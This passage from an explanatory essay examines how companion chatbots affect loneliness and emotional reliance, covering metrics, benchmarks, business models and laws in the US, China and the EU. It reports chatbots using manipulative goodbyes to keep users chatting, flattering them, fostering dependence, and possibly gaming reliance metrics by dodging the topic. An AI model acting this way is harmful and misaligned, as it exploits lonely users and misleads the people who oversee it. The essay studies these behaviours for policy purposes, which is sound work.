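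A good first impression of a chatbot conversation can also last. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 61.7% of people who talked to a chatbot about a breakup reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of the control group. Among those who answered a week later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%.

The wording of survey questions can change too. After five days of conversations, *Tailored to you* (2026) asked people whether they regretted what they had told the chatbot about themselves and whether they would do it again. Someone can enjoy confiding in a chatbot on Monday and regret it by Friday, and a thumbs-up given on Monday wouldn't capture that regret.

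A company that can't wait for real outcomes can simulate them. *RLHS* (2025) describes a method in which raters judge a chatbot's advice only after they see a simulated account of what happened next. In three kinds of advice task, this training served users' interests better than training on immediate ratings, and users remained satisfied. But the method depends on an accurate simulation. It is fairly easy to simulate whether a recommended laptop would have met a buyer's needs, but much harder to simulate whether two sisters will make up. If the simulation always showed reassurance working, the chatbot would learn to reassure users even when that wouldn't help them.

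A company can better measure what a lonely user lacks by asking about other people. It could ask how often users have eaten dinner alone, as Fréget and colleagues asked their French participants. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants had one conversation with an AI or a human stranger, then said which they would prefer to tell about their next important emotional experience. Talking to an AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen to talk to one. Asking about this preference gives an answer the same day, but it only measures an intention, and most people's alternative to a chatbot is a friend or relative, not a stranger. Contact with other people is also a crude target, because a chatbot rewarded for increasing it might nag people to go out or push a man to go back to a brother who bullies him.

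Tests for emotional reliance check conversations for warning signs. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) defines emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support. It becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. The paper categorises the behaviour that software can look for in long conversations and treats the possible consequences for relationships separately. This separation is sensible because a woman who types "you're the only one I tell" may have dropped her friends or never had any. A chatbot trained to reduce such signs might learn to change the subject whenever someone admits to needing it. That would lower the count, but the company would also hear less from the people it was worried about.

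Benchmarks test a chatbot before people use it. Kaffee and colleagues' benchmark scores single replies, whereas *CompanionBench* (2026) uses interactive conversations in Chinese and English. It tries to separate warmth from substance, such as knowing when to challenge someone and when not to rush to a solution. Models made for role play were immersive but scored near the bottom. A benchmark like this could stop a company from mistaking charm for good support. But once developers train on it, a model may learn the right phrases for the test, so a higher score would need checking against what happens to real users.

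### Choosing between two chatbots

Suppose a company has tested two versions of a chatbot for four weeks. The numbers are invented. Loneliness is scored from 0 to 60. The last column shows how much better version A did on each measure, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Version A | Version B | A's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average session | 24 minutes | 18 minutes | +0.30 |
| Same-day rating (1–5) | 4.4 | 4.2 | +0.20 |
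| Change in loneliness | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.10 |

To choose, the company multiplies each lead by a weight and adds up the results.

| Session length | Rating | Loneliness | A's total lead | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | +0.25 | A |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | +0.13 | A |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | +0.05 | A |
| 0% | 20% | 80% | −0.04 | B |

In the third row, the company ignores session length and gives loneliness half the weight, yet it still picks the version that makes people lonelier. Ratings respond more strongly than loneliness to a change in the chatbot, so equal weights favour ratings. With session length left out, the company picks version B only if loneliness gets more than two-thirds of the weight. A company could therefore make loneliness a joint top priority without changing its choices.

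The company could instead refuse to launch any version that made people lonelier. It would then choose version B however it weighted the other measures, provided it could trust the loneliness figure.

### Why slow measures are hard to use

For a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference in session length, the company needs about 175 people per version, compared with about 1,600 for the difference in loneliness. If one user in twenty answers a survey after four weeks, the company has to send it to 32,000 people per version, and those who gave up on the chatbot are probably the least likely to reply. OpenAI could do this easily, but a small companion app might not have enough users.

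Real effects may be even smaller. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To detect an effect of 0.05, the company would need about 6,300 answers per version. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the new feed and those who had gone six months without it.

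Denton and colleagues add that it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to one feature of a model, because so much else happens in the meantime. Diaries and repeated surveys are also difficult to run on a large scale, and their results usually arrive after the developers have finished the model. Designers of recommender systems had similar trouble earlier, when they set out to optimise for long-term value but mostly ended up measuring it by retention.

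Slow measures may therefore work better as a check on fast ones than as targets. For a random group of users, Facebook once removed some quality terms from its ranking formula, including the one that demoted clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.

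Both companies were still counting activity, but they could have asked the same groups how lonely they were or how often they ate alone. A chatbot company could keep a random group of users on an older version and ask them and other users the same questions. The answers would be more likely to stay informative if no team had the goal of improving them, because nobody would then have much reason to train the product to do so. The company would have to be patient, though, since Facebook's result after one month was in the wrong direction.

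## Changing conduct, business models and law

Some remedies set rules for how a product treats its users, change how the company earns money, or make certain designs illegal, without changing the metrics. For example, a company can stop its AI companion from begging people to stay without first collecting a month of loneliness scores.

### Rules for the conversation

The rule with the best evidence is to let people leave when they say goodbye. It protects autonomy, because someone who says goodnight has already decided to go. In De Freitas's experiments, manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people writing without making them expect to enjoy it more, so users would lose little if companies stopped using such replies. Letting people leave isn't meant to reduce loneliness, and nobody has shown that it does.

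Warmth serves the need to feel heard, and it is harder to write a rule about. Participants in Kirk's month-long trial became most attached to the moderately friendly chatbot, so moderate warmth may not be a safe compromise. The colder versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health, and some people who said goodbye to the coldest one ended up disliking it.

Flattery may be a better target than warmth. In Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson says that warmth and sycophancy "come from different behaviors in the model" and that the company can train and test them separately. Cheng's experiments give this some support, since a warm style alone didn't make people feel more in the right. But when Kirk's team steered a model to be friendlier, it also became more sycophantic. A developer who makes a chatbot warmer therefore needs to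 check whether it also agrees with people more.

In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that signs of personality and warmth encourage people to treat software as a social being, and that developers should present it mainly as a tool. A product presented this way would suit someone who wants a letter written, but would offer less to someone having a panic attack at two in the morning.

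OpenAI has responded partly by letting users choose ChatGPT's tone. This respects their autonomy, but the choice has the same weakness as any other revealed preference. When Ibrahim's participants tried three unlabelled chatbots, a small majority chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Axios also warns that a tailored tone can create false intimacy. A company could reduce the risk by offering warm and brisk voices that give the same advice.

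Telling people that they are talking to software keeps them from believing otherwise and helps them decide how much to confide. It can also make the conversation less comforting. People in Yin's experiment felt less heard when they thought AI had written the reply. But disclosure can help too, as Raveendhran and Foulk found that people worried less about being judged when they thought AI was comforting them. Both studies tested the effect of beliefs about a single message, so they can't show how a repeated notice affects someone who already knows they are talking to AI. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) argues that notices probably don't change much, and quotes a Reddit user with an AI partner: "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her".

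A label disclosing that a companion is an AI does little good if the companion contradicts it. An app can display "I am an AI" at the top of the screen while the character types that it cried all afternoon. A post by OpenAI staff, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, says that ChatGPT's default personality should be warm without trying to form emotional bonds. The post also rules out giving ChatGPT a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death.

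Encouraging contact with other people is the rule aimed most directly at relatedness, but the evidence for it is indirect. The students in Li's experiment became less lonely when they texted each other, and the French participants who talked to AI ate more dinners alone, but neither experiment tested a chatbot that encouraged people to see their friends. The suggestion also has to fit the person, because someone who has just written that she has nobody to ring will probably feel worse if the chatbot tells her to ring a friend.

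### Break reminders

A break reminder protects autonomy by giving people a chance to stop and think. The two-selves model shows why the reminder's timing matters. Take the user who wanted one item, gained 3 units from it and lost 0.5 on each later one, with a 0.9 chance of continuing each time. Suppose a reminder always makes her stop.

| Reminder | Average items seen | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- |
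| None | 10 | −1.5 |
| After the 20th item | 8.8 | −0.9 |
| After the 4th item | 3.4 | +1.8 |

The early reminder could even help the company, because without it she would eventually stop opening the app. But real people can dismiss the reminder and keep using the app, so these figures are the most it could achieve.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen reminders that appear after two or three hours of continuous use. These can interrupt a very long session, but someone can become dependent through short daily visits. Someone who writes to a chatbot from nine until half past ten every night would never see a reminder. Participants in Fang's trial averaged only about five minutes a day.

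An earlier reminder would reach more people but also interrupt more helpful conversations. Someone halfway through describing her husband's death may take "time for a break?" as a sign that she has gone on too long. The results on AI labels give some reason to expect this, because people feel less connected when they are told that a machine is answering. A company could delay the reminder until there is a pause in the conversation, or let people set their own limit in advance.

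### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. Claude shouldn't flatter people or encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. It should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted friend who cares about our ..." is.

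Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, a standard close to Railton's. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer judgement to fixed rules, partly because training Claude on a rigid rule could affect how it behaves in other situations. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. The drawback of judgement is that outsiders can't easily check it. They can see whether a chatbot pleaded with a user to stay, but they will disagree about whether she would endorse her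 reliance on it.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models are intended to behave, includes a section on respecting people's real-world ties that discourages replies that could add to isolation or emotional reliance. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company also trained its default model to discourage exclusive attachment, and that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment. Drawing the line at exclusive attachment is sensible because it leaves room for people who like talking to ChatGPT and also have friends.

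Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. It has published test results on suicide and self-harm conversations and on sycophancy, but a model could do well on both and still encourage someone to rely on it. The benchmark by Kaffee and colleagues comes closer to testing for this. A reply scores lower if it prolongs the chat beyond what the user needs or presents the AI as better than people, and higher if it directs the user to others. The four models tested mostly encouraged companionship, but they date from July 2025 or earlier, so the result can't show whether newer models follow the current documents.

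### What each business model rewards

Written norms are easier to keep when they don't cost the company money. Anthropic names AI companies' business incentives as one reason models might exploit people's emotions.

Suppose a chatbot costs five cents an hour to run. A woman uses it for ninety minutes a night, or 45 hours a month. The company could change it so that she is satisfied after twenty minutes, or 10 hours a month. With invented prices, its monthly profit from her would be:

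| How the company charges | 45 hours | 10 hours | She leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising, 15 cents an hour | $4.50 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Pay-per-use, 20 cents an hour | $6.75 | $1.50 | $0 |
| Flat subscription, $10 a month | $7.75 | $9.50 | $0 |

Advertising and pay-per-use both earn the company more when she spends longer evenings with the product. Pay-per-use shows her what each hour costs, which may help her stop, but people with the fewest others to talk to pay the most. With a flat subscription, the company earns $1.75 more if she uses the product less.

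The subscription still rewards retention, because the company loses all its profit from her if she no longer needs the app. It can also reward long sessions indirectly. Suppose 10% of people who chat for 45 hours cancel each month, so that they stay for ten months on average and each bring in $77.50 in profit. People who chat for 10 hours cost less to serve, but they may find the app easier to give up. If more than about 12.3% of them cancel each month, they bring in less profit than the heavier users. A subscription company therefore has a reason to watch session length if heavy use predicts renewal. Annual plans give her fewer chances to cancel, but the company still depends on her renewing.

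According to the Bennett School article, the UK Council for Psychotherapy has argued for public AI companions to take pressure off the health system. The article also cites figures showing that 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment, compared with 2,059 for planned physical treatment. A public chatbot would not depend on ads or subscription renewals, and the service running it could gain when people stopped needing it. But a health service judged by its waiting list might count people as helped once they had access to the chatbot, and a government short of money might offer it instead of a therapist. Some people would also hesitate to confide in software run by the state.

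The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Flourish, the one app in De Freitas's study that never used a manipulative farewell, belongs to such a company. That is encouraging, but it is only one example. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, and it is building an advertising business. The legal form lets directors reject harmful designs that would be profitable, but it doesn't remove the financial incentive to adopt them.

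### What the laws require

Laws can apply to every company at once, so a company that stops its chatbot from pleading with users to stay doesn't lose customers to competitors that continue the practice. Most American laws on companion chatbots deal with disclosure and suicide rather than dependence, at least for adults.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Limits on design for dependence | Notices and crisis duties |
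| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 243 | In force | None | AI notice, crisis protocol, break reminders for known minors |
| New York, Article 47 | In force | None | AI notice at the start and every three hours, crisis protocol |
| New York, S9051B | In force from 1 January 2027 | For minors | Ban on posing as human to minors, age checks |
| China, interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | For all ages | AI notice, two-hour reminders, crisis intervention |
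| EU, AI Act | Manipulation ban applies; AI notice due from August 2026 | Only for manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | AI notice |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot partly as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs", though philosophers and psychologists still dispute whether chatbots can do this. The operator must say that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

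According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the bill would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, and the final text contains neither requirement. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they made, but they don't have to report anything about dependence. The referral count is hard to interpret because it could rise when more users are in distress or when the software gets better at detecting distress.

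*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) created the state's first AI companion law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A product counts as an AI companion only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and sustains a personal dialogue. An assistant that meets the other two conditions but doesn't ask such questions may fall outside the law. This gap could be large, because most of the British adults in Kirk's sample who sought companionship or emotional support from AI had used general-purpose products.

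New York's second law, signed in October 2026, regulates the relationship between the user and the AI, but only for minors. The features it bans include flattery, emotional appeals and any suggestion that the AI has a relationship with the user, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. California also passed new laws for children in September 2026, one of which limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

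These laws are part of a wider trend. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve laws, all of which require AI notices and crisis protocols. Ten also protect minors, generally through measures against emotional manipulation and against features that maximise engagement, such as points. Nine take effect in 2027, so nobody yet knows how well they work.

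China's rules on AI companions address dependence among users of all ages. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains the measures article by article. Companies may not cater to users excessively, induce dependence or damage people's real relationships. They must make it easy to leave and must not keep the conversation going to obstruct someone who is leaving, which would rule out most of the chatbot farewells that De Freitas studied. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they must file a safety assessment before launch.

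The wording of China's AI companion rules leaves a lot open to interpretation. Latham & Watkins says the two-hour reminders are required for people who show signs of dependence, while Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* says they apply to everyone. The safety assessment covers how long people use a service but doesn't score dependence separately. Regulators trying to limit dependence may therefore end up measuring it by usage, which is how companies measure satisfaction.

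The EU has no law specifically for AI companions. The Bennett School article points out that the AI Act's rules on recognising emotions cover biometric data, such as faces and voices, but not what people type. But the article understates what the Act covers, which includes bans on manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, and on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A companion that talked a user into harming herself could well break those rules, but one that kept her up for ten extra minutes probably wouldn't. It is also unclear whether loneliness counts as a social situation under the Act.

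### Enforcement so far

Regulators have investigated chatbot companies more than they have punished them. Nearly a year after the US Federal Trade Commission questioned seven companies about their chatbots, its inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says several states had identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations at Character.AI. It also warns that a buyer could reverse the company's limits on minors because they are voluntary, which is a good argument for putting such limits into law.

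Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025. The fine was based on privacy law, not on whether the app made people dependent.

China's rules had the fastest effect. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Both shut down their customised personas on the day the rules came into force, but left their general assistants running. The shutdowns probably had more to do with regulators' power to suspend a service than with the fines, which reach only about $30,000 even when someone comes to harm.

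### Speech, privacy and lost support

American companies can challenge these laws as limits on free speech. In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she thought the bill might violate free-speech protections because it also covered artistic work. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill. A federal order issued in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws on free-speech and commerce grounds, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins.

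The free-speech objection is stronger against some rules than others. A ban on flattery regulates what a chatbot writes, and officials would have to decide when praise becomes flattery. A requirement that people be able to leave with one tap barely restricts speech. China's measures show why the distinction matters, because the article that bans inducing dependence also bans content that violates "socialist core values".

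To protect minors, a company has to estimate who is a minor, and to notice dependence, it has to examine private conversations. Both can intrude on users' privacy. New York's second law tries to make age checks less intrusive. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, companies must offer a way to verify age without government identification and delete the age data afterwards. Protecting privacy is harder when companies examine conversations. China requires companies to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger, which could save that person but might also lead others to hide suicidal thoughts. Records made for safety can also be put up for sale, as Character.AI later did with its risk scores and the chats.

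Strict rules can also take away support that people value. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar objection in 2025 when he vetoed a bill restricting minors' access to AI companions, saying that California couldn't prepare young people for AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". Companies may also remove a whole service because that is safer than working out which parts are legal.

This seems to have happened in China. The measures don't ban companions for adults, but adults lost theirs on Doubao and Qwen. The measures require companies to give notice before closing a service, and these users got ten days. Some had modelled a persona on a dead relative or partner and trained it for years to speak in that person's voice. Just Security reports that the shutdown relieved some parents, while users mourned online. Smaller apps kept running, so people who moved to them may now have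 less protection than before.
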